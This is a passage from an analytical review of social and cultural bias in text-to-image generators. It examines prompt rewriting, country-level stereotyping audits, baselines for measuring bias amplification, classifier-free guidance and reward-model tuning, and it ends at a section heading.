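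The markedness tests also use both halves of CLIP, while Stable Diffusion uses only the text half to interpret a prompt. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (2024) found social bias in each half separately. But that finding doesn't show how much of the markedness result applies to Stable Diffusion, whose versions use larger CLIP models than the one tested.

Some earlier generators used both halves of CLIP, repeatedly changing a picture to raise its CLIP score for the prompt. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* describes an experiment by Wolfe and Caliskan in which these generators started from a picture of a Black person and could lighten the person's skin when the prompt mentioned national identity. The experiment shows that an association in CLIP can change who is drawn, but it doesn't address whether generators exaggerate a marked group's features.

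A direct test would measure how strongly the encoder marks each of many groups and how much the generator exaggerates each one, then check whether the two are correlated. Even a strong correlation wouldn't prove that the encoder was responsible, because the generator also learns from captions. Researchers would also need to retrain the generator on the same pictures and captions, changing only the encoder.

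### Language models as text encoders

Many newer generators use a language model to interpret prompts, either alongside CLIP or instead of it. Imagen uses T5, which Google trained on text alone, and Flux combines T5 with CLIP. SANA uses Gemma, another Google language model. Results for CLIP don't necessarily apply to these encoders, and the same test can't be run on T5 because it can't turn a photograph into a vector.

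A language model used as the text encoder may have similar problems, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 described marked groups in distinctive terms in Cheng and colleagues' tests. But a language model is trained on far more varied sentences than CLIP, including many about people from marked groups doing unremarkable things. It might therefore handle a prompt for an Egyptian man cooking in an apron better, because it represents the apron and the cooking more precisely.

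The finished images are only indirect evidence of the text encoder's effect. SANA, which uses a language model instead of CLIP, nearly always drew women for "a person", so switching to a language model doesn't guarantee a balanced default. But SANA's training pictures and captions also differ from those of older generators, so its encoder may have little to do with the result.

The skew in the wedding example comes entirely from the captions, so a better encoder would not remove it. Developers now often use captions written by models to improve their training data. A model that described every wedding in the same detail could reduce the skew, but it may also introduce skews of its own. When Zhao and colleagues tested six captioning systems, one added racial or cultural labels to 14 pictures, ten of which had no such labels in their human captions. It wrongly described one street scene as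 focusing on a Mexican restaurant.

Girrbach and colleagues prompted their captioning model to stick to objective details. In the examples they print, it mentions no racial or cultural group when describing people in a blazer, a T-shirt and a sweater, but it describes a person in a white robe and headscarf as wearing "traditional Middle Eastern attire". A few examples can't establish a pattern, but the same kind of labelling caused over-emphasis in the wedding photos, where the group's name appeared mainly when people wore clothes associated with it.

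## What automatic prompt rewriting adds

When Urman and colleagues asked DALL-E 3 for an image of an opposition politician in Australia, the system first rewrote the prompt, adding the Sydney Opera House in the background and a koala in the foreground. Such a prompt could lead even a generator trained on perfectly balanced pictures and captions to draw a koala.

### Why companies rewrite prompts

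The technical reason for rewriting prompts is that a model trained on long captions does worse with short prompts. Betker, Goh and colleagues explain in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* that people who caption pictures tend to leave out details such as the sink in a kitchen. OpenAI therefore trained a captioning model to write long, detailed descriptions, which made up 95% of DALL-E 3's training captions. To make short prompts work better, OpenAI has GPT-4 expand them by inventing plausible details.

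Stereotypes can enter with those plausible details. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, a guide for developers, gives a harmless example. Automatic rewriting added the Space Needle, Puget Sound and a snow-covered Mount Rainier to the prompt "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline". These features best distinguish Seattle from other cities, much as a wheelchair distinguishes disabled people from everyone else.

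Companies also use rewriting to enforce their rules. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), ChatGPT removes the names of public figures, replaces branded objects with generic ones, and describes more varied people when the user hasn't said who should appear. OpenAI also acknowledges there that automatic rewriting may carry "inherent biases". Early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human characteristics to things that weren't human.

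Ordinary users used to have more access to the rewritten text. Willison (2023) noted that ChatGPT users could read it by clicking on a picture. Around March 2026, xAI stopped giving it even to developers, so Urman and colleagues' audit does not include xAI's system. OpenAI's current developer guide still describes automatic rewriting, for models that now include GPT Image 2.5. Microsoft did not let its customers turn rewriting off for DALL-E 3, which it retired in March 2026. According to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, developers can turn it off for Imagen 4, though Google warns that picture quality may suffer.

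Rewriting doesn't always help the user either. The Decoder reported on an experiment at the University of California, Berkeley, in which 1,891 people used different versions of DALL-E. Those using DALL-E 3 did better than those using DALL-E 2, but automatic rewriting removed nearly 58% of that advantage.

### How language models describe marked groups

Research on language models gave reason to expect stereotypes in rewritten prompts before anyone audited them. When Cheng and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to describe imagined people, the words that set marked groups apart were mostly flattering. "Petite" and "delicate" distinguished Asian women, "vibrant" and "curvaceous" Latina women, and "strength" and "resilience" Black women. "Culture", "heritage" and "proud" were distinctive of several groups, but not of white people. After the researchers removed explicit mentions of race and gender,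 a simple classifier could still identify the group in 96% of GPT-4's descriptions.

A standard sentiment tool rated none of the distinctive words as negative, so a filter for offensive language would miss them. When people wrote descriptions from the same kind of prompt, they used a wider range of words than the models did from a published list of stereotypes about Black and white Americans, including insulting ones. The models used only the words that sounded positive or neutral, but used them more often.

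However, counting words from a list can mislead. GPT-3.5's descriptions of white people contained more words from the list of Black stereotypes than its descriptions of Black people did, because the list includes "tall" and "athletic". Cheng and colleagues' method avoids this problem because it doesn't need a list.

Many of the distinctive words would be easy to draw. Descriptions of Middle Eastern people often mentioned headscarves and flowing clothes, and one compared the person's eyeliner to that of ancient Egyptian royalty. A rewritten prompt containing such words would steer the image generator towards those features. But the researchers had asked the models to describe someone by race and gender, which invites this kind of detail, unlike a request for a lawyer or a living room.

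### An audit of 8,960 prompts

Urman and colleagues tested such ordinary requests by writing 280 short descriptions of everyday situations, 20 for each of 14 topics such as housing, politics, religion and policing. They first submitted each one in English without naming a country, and used the automatically rewritten version as the unmarked baseline. They then added a country and translated the prompt into a language people use there, so they submitted "a living room in Italy" in Italian. Native speakers checked the translations.

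The audit covers 25 countries and territories and 15 languages. Some places appear in more than one language (for example, Switzerland in German, French and Italian), which gives 31 pairings of language and place. Adding the baseline gives 32 sets of 280 prompts, or 8,960 in total.

The researchers sent the prompts to DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT Image 1.5 in April 2026. OpenAI lets developers choose which language model rewrites prompts for GPT Image, and the researchers chose GPT-5.4 nano to save money. It turned "a lawyer in Finland" into a lawyer in front of snow-dusted buildings, with a Finnish flag motif. DALL-E 3 turned a person doing sports in Egypt into someone running beside the Nile with the pyramids behind them.

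DALL-E 3 also treated countries differently before any rewriting took place. It refused 72% of the political prompts about China and 50% of those written in Russian about Russia, but fewer than 17% of those about English-speaking countries. The refused prompts are missing from the results below, but they make up less than 2% of the total.

### The United States is closest to the default

The Contextual Markedness Score measures how much a rewritten prompt changes when the user names a country. Software turns two rewritten prompts into vectors, one for the request without a country and one for the same request with it. The score is:

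1 − cosine similarity of the two vectors

As a simplified example with two numbers per vector instead of hundreds, suppose the rewritten version of "a lawyer" has the vector (1, 0), "a lawyer in the United States" has (0.8, 0.6) and "a lawyer in Finland" has (0.6, 0.8). The similarities to the baseline are 0.8 and 0.6, so the scores are 0.2 for the United States and 0.4 for Finland. The researchers averaged these scores over all the prompts for each pairing.

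The United States had the lowest average in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31. The United Kingdom came next (0.24 to 0.35), followed by Germany. Finland had the highest average when the prompts were in Finnish, reaching 0.47 in DALL-E 3, with Middle Eastern and North African countries close behind. Two systems agreed on which of any two pairings was more marked about 80% of the time. The length of the rewritten prompts explained almost none of the variation.

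Part of every score probably has nothing to do with culture, because two rewrites of the same prompt would differ somewhat by chance, and the word "Finland" alone would shift a vector. Running the baseline prompts twice would show how much to subtract. This part is probably about the same for all countries, so it affects the size of the scores more than their order.

Language is a more serious problem for the order of the countries, because it changes with the country. The American and British prompts were in English, like the baseline, while the Finnish ones had to be translated. GPT Image also returned 53% of its rewritten prompts in languages other than English, and the researchers used software to translate those back. Some of Finland's distance from the baseline may therefore come from translation. Submitting "a lawyer in Finland" in English would separate the effect of the country from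 that of translation.

### Snow in nearly every prompt

A high markedness score can be perfectly appropriate, since a living room in Cairo needn't look like one in Ohio. The Cultural Flattening Score is meant to detect a narrower problem, in which the rewriting adds the same few words whatever the user asks for. It is the average of two proportions:

(term prevalence + term spread) ÷ 2

Prevalence and spread both rely on a standard measure of how distinctive a word is, which is high when the word is common in one country's rewritten prompts and rare in the others'. Prevalence is the share of the added vocabulary that passes a threshold for distinctiveness. Spread is the share of prompts that contain at least one of the country's ten most distinctive words. The researchers excluded country names, city names and many landmarks.

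Suppose the rewriting adds 500 different words to a country's 280 prompts, that 90 of those words are distinctive, and that 224 of the prompts contain at least one of the top ten. Prevalence is 90 ÷ 500 = 0.18, spread is 224 ÷ 280 = 0.80, and the score is 0.49.

The actual results for Switzerland and Finland are similar. Switzerland scored above 0.48 in every system and all three languages. Finland reached 0.55 in GPT Image with Swedish prompts. Only 15% to 22% of the words added for the Swiss and Nordic pairings were distinctive, but at least one of the top ten appeared in 77% to 96% of the prompts. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest average scores.

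The table lists the five most distinctive words that DALL-E 3's rewriting added for some of the countries.

| Country (language of the prompt) | Most distinctive added words |
|---|---|
| Finland (Finnish) | winter, snow, lake, northern, pine |
| Switzerland (German) | alps, chalet, alpine, snow, lake |
| Egypt (Arabic) | pyramid, palm, sphinx, desert, galabeya |
| Saudi Arabia (Arabic) | desert, abaya, thobe, dune, shemagh |
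| Mexico (Spanish) | cactus, mariachi, sombrero, papel, picado |
| Germany (German) | timber, pretzel, beer, stein, gothic |
| United Kingdom (English) | decker, double, jack, telephone, victorian |
| United States (English) | skyscraper, suburban, eagle, lawn, picket |

The words listed for Germany are as stereotyped as any in the table, yet Germany is among the least flattened countries. This suggests that a country can be heavily stereotyped without being heavily flattened, even though Urman and colleagues define stereotyping as a kind of flattening. This is probably because a pretzel belongs in only some pictures, while snow and mountains can go behind a politician, a wedding or an advertisement. The flattening score may therefore be highest for countries that people associate with a landscape or a climate.

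The way the score combines its two parts also favours this result. The researchers say they chose the ordinary average to penalise imbalance between prevalence and spread, but a geometric mean would penalise it more. In the example above, the geometric mean would be √(0.18 × 0.80), or 0.38. A country with 0.40 on both measures would score 0.40 either way, ranking below the first country on the ordinary average but above it on the geometric mean. Switzerland's exact rank is therefore less informative than the fact that Alpine words appeared in most of its prompts.

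Language is less of a concern here, because the Swiss prompts produced nearly the same list of words in German, French and Italian. Imagen 4's rewriting even added "lederhosen" so often that it was among the ten most distinctive words for the French and Italian versions. A Swiss rater had objected to Bavarian lederhosen in pictures from Gemini, another Google system, and the lederhosen in both cases may have a similar origin.

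### Wealthy countries are marked too

Heavy marking appears to depend on how far a place is from the American and British default, and disadvantage alone can't explain it. Switzerland and Finland are rich, European and mostly white, so if marking depended only on disadvantage, their prompts should have changed less than those for Romania or Mexico. Yet Finland was marked as heavily as any country in the audit, and Romania was one of the least flattened.

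White people are the unmarked group in Cheng and colleagues' study, but a white person can evidently still belong to a marked country. Marking also harms some countries more than others. For example, fondue makes Switzerland look quaint, while pyramids behind every Egyptian can make modern Egypt look ancient.

### What happens without the rewriting

Rewriting can't be the only source of such pictures. Ghosh and colleagues found images that showed people in traditional dress whatever they were doing. Most of these came from Stable Diffusion XL, which has no rewriting step. In the three commercial systems, only 33% to 46% of the words that best distinguished a country's pictures were also among the most distinctive words in its rewritten prompts. Even this overlap doesn't prove that rewriting was responsible, because the image generator might have drawn an Alpine scene, for example, without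 the rewriting.

To isolate the effect of rewriting, Urman and colleagues took the English-language prompts for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India. They gave both the original prompts and GPT Image's rewritten versions to two models that don't rewrite prompts, SDXL Lightning (a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL) and Flux 2 Dev. They kept all other settings the same. A separate model then described each picture, and the researchers compared the descriptions.

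The table gives some of the clearest changes, as the share of descriptions containing a word.

| Country and model | Word | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, Flux 2 | union (as in Union Jack) | 12% | 40% |
| United Kingdom, SDXL | decker | 1% | 13% |
| Australia, Flux 2 | desert | 0% | 14% |
| United States, Flux 2 | suburban | 2% | 13% |
| India, Flux 2 | kurta | 8% | 17% |
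| India, SDXL | unpaved | 7% | 0% |

This is good evidence that rewriting causes some of the stereotyping, since both versions of each prompt named the country and only the rewriting differed. The overall scores are harder to interpret, because any added detail may make a picture differ more from a plain one, even if it isn't a stereotype. Rewriting moved the descriptions further from the baseline in both models, and the increase was statistically clear in every case except India with SDXL. But in Flux 2 the largest typical increase was for the United States, the least marked country.

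The flattening scores for the pictures are even less reliable. The published value for the United Kingdom in Flux 2 rises from 0.85 to 1.29, but an average of two proportions can't exceed 1. Either the researchers calculated the picture scores differently or the table contains an error, so the changes in individual words are better evidence.

India is a partial exception because the image models produced Indian stereotypes even from the original prompts, including bindis, dhotis and curry. The rewriting added marigolds, rangoli patterns and the Taj Mahal. For the other countries, Urman and colleagues describe the words found only with the original prompts as mostly noise. For India, these words for SDXL included "unpaved" and "barefoot", which recall the poverty that Bianchi and colleagues found in pictures of Africa. The rewriting may have replaced some images of Indian poverty with festive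 ones.

The main test uses English prompts for four countries, none of which is among the most heavily marked or flattened. The researchers therefore ran a smaller test on Switzerland. They compared prompts translated into German, French or Italian with English prompts that ended "in Switzerland", and then with rewritten versions of the English prompts. Even when the prompts stayed in English, rewriting added lederhosen and fondue. The researchers have not run this test on Finland, Egypt or Saudi Arabia.

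All the rewritten prompts in these tests came from GPT-5.4 nano, and a larger model might use fewer clichés, or different ones. Imagen 4 would allow a more direct test, because Google lets developers switch off its prompt rewriting. Researchers could run the same prompts with and without rewriting in the system that people use.

### Assumptions about who is in the picture

Rewriting can also add a gender or age that the user didn't specify. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025), Park, An and colleagues had the language model Qwen2.5 expand 256 plain prompts, such as "a botanist", into long descriptions. The model often added words such as "his" or "woman", or an age such as "late 40s".

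The researchers compared the expanded prompts with three other sets: plain prompts, prompts that named an attribute ("an Asian botanist"), and prompts that also added an activity. This made 1,024 prompts, and eight models drew ten pictures for each. Software then labelled the people's gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. The bias score runs from 0, when the pictures are evenly split between groups, to 1, when they are as one-sided as possible. It leaves out any attribute that the prompt specifies.

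The researchers report scores from one of the labelling models for six of the eight generators, and all six were more skewed with the expanded prompts than with the plain ones. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score rose from 0.77 to 0.86. Some of the increase may come from the study's design, because all ten pictures shared one expanded text. A system that rewrote the prompt for each picture might describe a man in one and a woman in the next.

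The study mainly compares four models that use a language model to interpret the prompt, including SANA 1.5 and Qwen-Image, with four that use older text encoders. On average, the first group produced more skewed pictures. But when GPT-4o labelled the pictures, FLUX.1 Kontext, which has an older encoder, scored 0.89 and SANA 1.5 only 0.86. Differences in the training pictures could also explain the average gap between the groups.

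Park and colleagues suspected that the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that tells the language model how to interpret each request, contributed to the bias. This is related to rewriting, but Qwen-Image's language model passes vectors to the image generator without writing a new prompt. Removing the instructions weakened the gender associations in those vectors but barely changed the pictures. The average bias score fell from 0.90 to 0.89 for Qwen-Image and from 0.88 to 0.87 for SANA 1.5, so the system prompt can account for only a small part of the bias.

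The proposed remedy, FairPro, replaces the standing instructions with new ones for each request. The language model reads the user's prompt, lists stereotypes it might trigger, and writes instructions that keep whatever the user specified and vary the rest. "A female data engineer" should still produce women, but of different ages and ethnicities. FairPro doesn't change the image generator. The table gives the bias scores for the plain job prompts.

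| Method | Qwen-Image | SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Default instructions | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| No instructions | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| Fairness instructions written without seeing the prompt | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| Rewriting the user's prompt to be fairer | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| FairPro | 0.804 | 0.746 |

General fairness instructions made both Qwen-Image and SANA 1.5 slightly more skewed. Rewriting the user's prompt had little effect, perhaps because the new wording was vague. In one case, it changed "A doctor" to "A healthcare professional in diverse settings", which doesn't specify who the doctor is. FairPro worked better than either method, and added 5% to Qwen-Image's running time and 23% to SANA 1.5's.

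Both models were still far from an even split, and SANA 1.5's pictures matched the plain job prompts slightly less well. Across all the prompts, FairPro reduced the skew in gender much more than the skew in age. An even split is also a questionable target for some attributes, since few jobs have equal numbers of workers in every age group. Park and colleagues tested how FairPro affected the demographics and general variety of the pictures, so it remains unknown whether similar instructions would stop a model from adding snow to a picture of a Finnish lawyer.

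## Whether models add bias beyond their training data

Captions and rewritten prompts can skew a picture before the generator draws anything. The generator may then copy that skew, reduce it or add to it, and only the last of these is bias amplification. The calculation is a subtraction:

amplification = skew of the output − skew of the baseline

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, measured skew as the distance from an even split between men and women. Women were about 25% of the engineers in Stable Diffusion's training images but about 10% of the engineers it drew. The skew therefore grew from 25 to 40 percentage points, an amplification of about 15 points.

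### How the baseline changes the answer

Other baselines give anything from 0 to 40 points for the same engineers.

| Baseline | Women among engineers | Skew of the baseline | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50% | 0 | 40 |
| All training images of engineers | 25% | 25 | 15 |
| American workforce, 2023 | 16% | 34 | 6 |
| Training images whose captions state no gender | 10% | 40 | 0 |

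The workforce figure comes from Gupta and Brown, who matched their 20 jobs to American labour statistics. Comparing the pictures with an even split shows how one-sided they are, and comparing them with the workforce figure shows how badly they misrepresent American engineers. Only a comparison with the training images can show what the model added, and the result still depends on which training images one counts.

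The subtraction also doesn't account for the direction of the skew. If women made up 75% of a job's training images and 25% of the output, both skews would be 25 points and the amplification would be zero, even though the majority had switched from women to men. Seshadri and colleagues therefore left out occupations where this happened. Gupta and Brown instead subtracted women's share of a job's workforce from their share of the images. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew 55% of teachers as women, 19 points below the 74% in the American workforce. The first formula would give a 19-point reduction in skew for the same figures, because 55% is closer to an even split than 74%.

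The reverse is true of pilots. The three older versions of Stable Diffusion drew 12% to 20% of pilots as women, which is very uneven but higher than the 9% of real pilots who are women.

Labour statistics can also leave it unclear which baseline to use. The same four models drew only 8% to 20% of cleaners as women. About 29% of American janitors are women, compared with 89% of maids and housekeepers, so the shortfall is 9 to 21 percentage points if cleaners are compared with janitors, or 69 to 81 if they are compared with maids and housekeepers. Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46% and advised caution.

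Many papers that report amplification don't compare a model's images with its training data. Bianchi and colleagues use "amplifies" in their title, and one of their main comparisons is with American workers. A classifier labelled 99% of Stable Diffusion's software developers as white, while 56% of American software developers identified as white. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, urge caution about calling this amplification, partly because a skew copied from the training data calls for better data, while one added by the model calls for changes to the model or the way it generates images.

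### What "magnifies" means in nine languages

In *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (2024), Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues used an even gender split as their baseline. They wrote prompts for 150 occupations and 20 adjectives, such as "ambitious", and had native speakers check the translations. They then generated more than 1.8 million portraits with five models, measured how far the gender mix for each prompt was from 50%, and averaged these distances.

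A model that drew 10% of engineers as women would score 0.40 on this measure. If it drew 25%, as in the training images above, it would still score 0.25. With 100 images per prompt, a model that chose gender by coin flip would score about 0.04 by chance. All five models scored well above that in the languages they supported, so their output was clearly skewed, but the score can't show whether they amplified a skew in their training data.

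"Magnifies" better fits another finding, where the baseline is the same model in another language. A model could be much more skewed in one language than another, as when MultiFusion received prompts in Spanish instead of French. Grammar didn't clearly explain these differences, since both languages have masculine and feminine nouns for occupations.

If an even split counts as unbiased, a model can also score well when it fails to follow the prompt. When the models received prompts in languages they hadn't been trained to handle, they often produced almost random images, and their bias scores fell close to the level expected from chance.

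Friedrich and colleagues accept that no single reference distribution is correct, but argue that their choice of an even split is reasonable for models used worldwide. A press release from the Technical University of Munich (Rinner, 2025) omits this qualification and reports that the models "not only reflect gender biases, but also amplify them". Most readers would probably take this to mean that the models are more biased than their training data or the world.

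### Matching the captions to the prompts

Seshadri and colleagues compared generated images with the training data, which most studies don't do. For each of 62 occupations, they used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 to generate 500 images from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They also sampled 500 training pictures per occupation whose captions mentioned it. They kept only pictures with a single face whose gender CLIP could label with at least 90% confidence.

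At first, the models seemed to amplify gender bias by about 12 points on average. But the test prompts never stated a gender, while 59.5% of the training captions did, more often for the less expected gender. For example, captions specified gender for 68% of female mechanics and 30% of male ones. This is the same selective captioning as in the wedding example, and it means that many of the pictures of women have captions unlike the test prompt.

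The same word could also refer to different people in captions and prompts. "President" in a caption might mean the head of a company or a sports association, but when the prompt used the word alone, the model usually drew a national leader. The researchers therefore tried leaving out captions that stated a gender, selecting the captions closest in meaning to the prompt, and doing both.

| Training pictures used as the baseline | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
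|---|---|---|
| Random captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Only captions that state no gender | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Similar captions that state no gender | 4.35 | 3.59 |

Matching removed about two-thirds of the apparent amplification. In version 1.4, the remaining amplification ranged from 1.11 points for the prompt "A photo of the face of" to 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of". For two of the four prompts, it was too small to distinguish from zero.

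The researchers then removed the mismatch entirely by using the training captions as prompts, and average amplification fell to 0.68 points. This average is a weak test, because a caption such as "female mechanic" specifies which gender to draw, and the model drew the stated gender 98% of the time. Captions that stated no gender are a better test, and for those the amplification was 2.05 points.

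These results are good evidence that the two models mostly reproduced the gender patterns in their captions. But users seldom write prompts like captions, and the output they get is still unbalanced, with a prompt for "an engineer" producing a woman about one time in ten.

The averages may also miss some of the worst cases, because they exclude occupations where the majority gender differs between the training data and the output. The study covers only gender in occupations, and nobody appears to have made the same comparison for clothing or scenery, so it isn't known whether the sombreros and pyramids are more common in the output than in comparable training pictures.

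Nobody seems to have repeated the study on newer models either. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) provides the closest evidence. It tested six open models, including Qwen-Image, HunyuanImage 2.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and all six drew nurses only as women. Any of these models whose training pictures of nurses included men must therefore have amplified the skew. But if captions nearly always say "male nurse" when the nurse is a man, the pictures captioned only "nurse" may show almost only women, and matching could again remove most of the difference.

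### How guidance could exaggerate a feature

One possible source of genuine amplification is guidance. At each step in removing the noise, the model makes one prediction using the prompt (conditional) and one without it (unconditional). It then combines them:

guided prediction = unconditional + w × (conditional − unconditional)

When the guidance scale w is 0, the prompt has no effect, and when w is 1, the model uses the conditional prediction unchanged. Higher values move the image beyond that prediction, further from what the model would draw without a prompt. Developers use higher values because the images look better and match the prompt more closely. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual settings as 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 7 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 4 for FLUX.2.

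In an idealised version of guidance, the effect on any feature of the image is simple to calculate:

odds after guidance = odds in all images × (likelihood ratio)^w

The likelihood ratio is the odds of the feature when the prompt names the group, divided by its odds in all images. Suppose a headdress appears in 1% of all images and in 40% of those whose prompt names a certain group. Its odds are 0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 0.667 with the name and 0.01 ÷ 0.99 = 0.0101 overall, so the ratio is 66. At w = 2, the odds become 0.0101 × 66² = 44, which is a probability of about 98%.

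Suppose also that jeans appear in 30% of all images and 20% of those with the group's name. The odds ratio is 0.58, and guidance makes jeans rarer.

| w | Images with a headdress | Images with jeans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 30% |
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 98% | 13% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 5% |

Guidance doesn't change a feature that is equally common with and without the name. It would therefore favour the same kind of distinctive cue that Lichtenberg and colleagues used to explain the wheelchairs. This can happen even if neither the caption writers nor the text encoder exaggerate anything.

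This calculation treats every picture with a headdress as fitting the group's name equally well. Real sampling only approximates it, because the model applies guidance to noisy, half-finished images. The results for engineers suggest that the difference can be large. Suppose that, without guidance, Stable Diffusion drew 10% women among engineers, as in the training images whose captions don't mention gender, and equal numbers of men and women when given no prompt. The formula would then reduce the share of women to about 1% at w = 2. Yet about 10% of the engineers it drew were women. Either the model draws many more than 10% women without guidance, or guidance affects gender much less than the formula implies.

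Guidance also does more than strengthen the prompt, and its effects differ between early and late steps. *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) found that while the image is very noisy, the difference between the two predictions mostly reflects the prompt, and guidance at that stage made a set of images less like real ones. In later steps, the difference consists largely of the model's own errors, and guidance helped. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Jin, Shi and Gu, 2025) also found that strong early guidance reduces the overall variety of the images, while strong late guidance removes fine variation. If the early steps also determine who is in the picture and what they wear, weakening guidance in those steps might reduce over-emphasis with little loss of quality. Neither paper tested this on social features.

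### Experiments that change the guidance

Roos and colleagues avoided the problem of matching captions by training small models on data with a known skew. In one dataset, most young faces were women's and most old faces were men's. In another, each handwritten digit usually had a particular background colour. The generated images could be less skewed than the training data with weak guidance, but were more skewed with strong guidance. The same trained model produced both results, so the difference must have come from how the images were generated.

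For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the researchers varied the number of drawing steps instead of the guidance. The share of men among "lawyers" ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% and tended to rise with the number of steps. They suspect that fewer steps introduce small errors that allow rarer kinds of image to appear.

Kim and colleagues tested five guidance settings in each of three full-sized models, Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2, by generating portraits of people in 33 occupations. In FLUX.2, the share of women in an occupation varied by an average of 15.9 percentage points between settings.

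They then looked at 25 occupations with US workforce figures, using four prompt wordings for each. In FLUX.2, stronger guidance increased the majority in 96% of cases where most real workers are men, but in only 40% of those where most are women. The figures for Stable Diffusion 3 were closer, at 75% and 71%. In both models, the average increase was also larger for men. This could help explain why Girrbach and colleagues found that image models enlarge male majorities more often than female ones.

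Kim and colleagues infer that the models draw more women than men when given no prompt, and that guidance therefore pushes images towards men. In both models, guidance stopped adding men and began adding women only when the occupation was already a little over 60% female. If women are 62% of the people a model draws without a prompt and 55% of those it draws for some occupation at w = 1, then by the idealised formula, guidance at w = 4 would turn that small female majority into a minority of about 34%.

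Kim and colleagues tested this by shifting the embedding of the blank prompt towards "male". In Stable Diffusion 3, the turning point moved to 52% and the difference between male and female amplification nearly disappeared. In FLUX.2, the turning point moved to 50% and the difference almost halved. They changed only the guidance, so this is strong evidence that guidance causes some of the skew. CLIP labelled people's gender, but a constant labelling error would not easily produce a change that depended on the guidance setting.

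These experiments measured gender, race, age and background colours but not headdresses, so the worked example remains a prediction. Researchers could test it by repeating Ghosh and colleagues' prompts about Sudanese tennis players at several guidance settings and counting how many players wear robes. If guidance is responsible, robes should become much rarer as w approaches 1.

### Tuning on people's preferences

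Developers may add another skew after the main training, when they tune a model to produce images that people like. They usually collect human choices between images, train a reward model to predict those choices, and adjust the generator so that its images score higher on that model.

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, studied what several widely used reward models favour. They began with noise that made a generator draw, for example, an Asian woman for "a photo of a doctor". They then adjusted the noise to raise the reward score, without changing the prompt or the generator. With the reward model HPS, 89% of the people who did not look white at the start looked white at the end. The figure was 76% for ImageReward and 36% when CLIP supplied the score. People who looked white at the start nearly always stayed that way.

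Gender also changed, with ImageReward turning more than 39% of the women into men. A third preference model, PickScore, made pictures more sexual, raising the share that a classifier flagged as unsafe by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

The same researchers used reward models to score sets of faces that differed mainly in race or gender. The models tended to give men higher scores for jobs that American men mostly do, and women higher scores for jobs that women mostly do. The exceptions favoured men, who scored higher for a substantial number of mostly female jobs. HPS and ImageReward ranked white people highest even for descriptions such as "dishonest", so they seem to give white faces higher scores in general rather than simply associating them with good qualities.

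Even a small preference of this kind could have a large effect if a system draws several images and keeps the highest-scoring one. Suppose a quarter of the engineers it draws are women and the reward model always scores men higher. If the system keeps the best of four images, a woman will appear only when all four show women, which happens 0.4% of the time. Real reward models are less consistent, but selection can still enlarge a skew in this way without any retraining.

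The main experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about finished products. It adjusted the noise for single images, while developers usually tune the generator itself. It also used CLIP to classify people's apparent race, and HPS and PickScore are also built from CLIP. Raising a CLIP-based score might therefore change the race label more than the face, though the published examples show visible changes.

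Two other studies show that tuning can move bias in either direction. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) trained one reward model to favour men and another to favour women, then used each to tune the same video generator. Each time, the gender balance of the videos shifted towards the gender the reward model favoured. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) reduced gender and race bias in images by comparing groups of outputs instead of single ones. This makes sense because a person comparing sets of doctor pictures can choose the more varied set, which is impossible when comparing single pictures. None of these studies measured how much tuning has added to the bias of current commercial models.

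### How well Ferreira's explanation holds up

Ferreira attributes amplification to especially strong links between marked features and social categories in the model's embeddings. Such links are plausible but largely untested for image generators. Ferreira did not measure any embeddings, and the markedness tests on CLIP don't establish how strongly CLIP associates a group's name with features such as a headdress or a run-down house.

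Better evidence supports the idea that one association can dominate when a model fills in a picture, although the mechanism is different. Guidance can make a distinctive feature dominate, and Kim and colleagues changed who appeared in the pictures by altering one embedding. But guidance depends on the difference between two predictions by the image generator, which has learned its own associations from the training pictures. A strong link in the text encoder might contribute to that difference without being its main cause. Seshadri and colleagues say they couldn't separate the encoder's effect from that of the rest of the system.

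Embeddings could also add bias less directly. Kuchlous et al. (2024), in *Bias Begets Bias*, found that CLIP gives lower prompt-matching scores to image models with balanced output. A developer choosing between models by those scores could therefore pick the more skewed one. This would happen before anyone typed a prompt, so it differs from Ferreira's account of how a model fills in an image.

Ferreira cites three studies for his claim that models exceed the bias in their training data, and none supports it well. Bianchi and colleagues compared generated images of software developers with the American workforce, not with the models' training data. A 2017 paper by Jieyu Zhao and others did find amplification relative to training data, but in models that label existing images. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, most of the apparent amplification disappeared once the training captions matched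 the prompts.

His stronger claim, that over-emphasis is inherent in how the models work, is harder to defend. By changing how a single trained model drew images, Roos and colleagues could make its output either more biased or less biased than the training data. They tested images of digits and faces, which are much simpler than a picture of a Sudanese tennis player, but if the same holds for clothing, over-emphasis would depend partly on a setting that developers can change.

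## Correcting the default by naming groups

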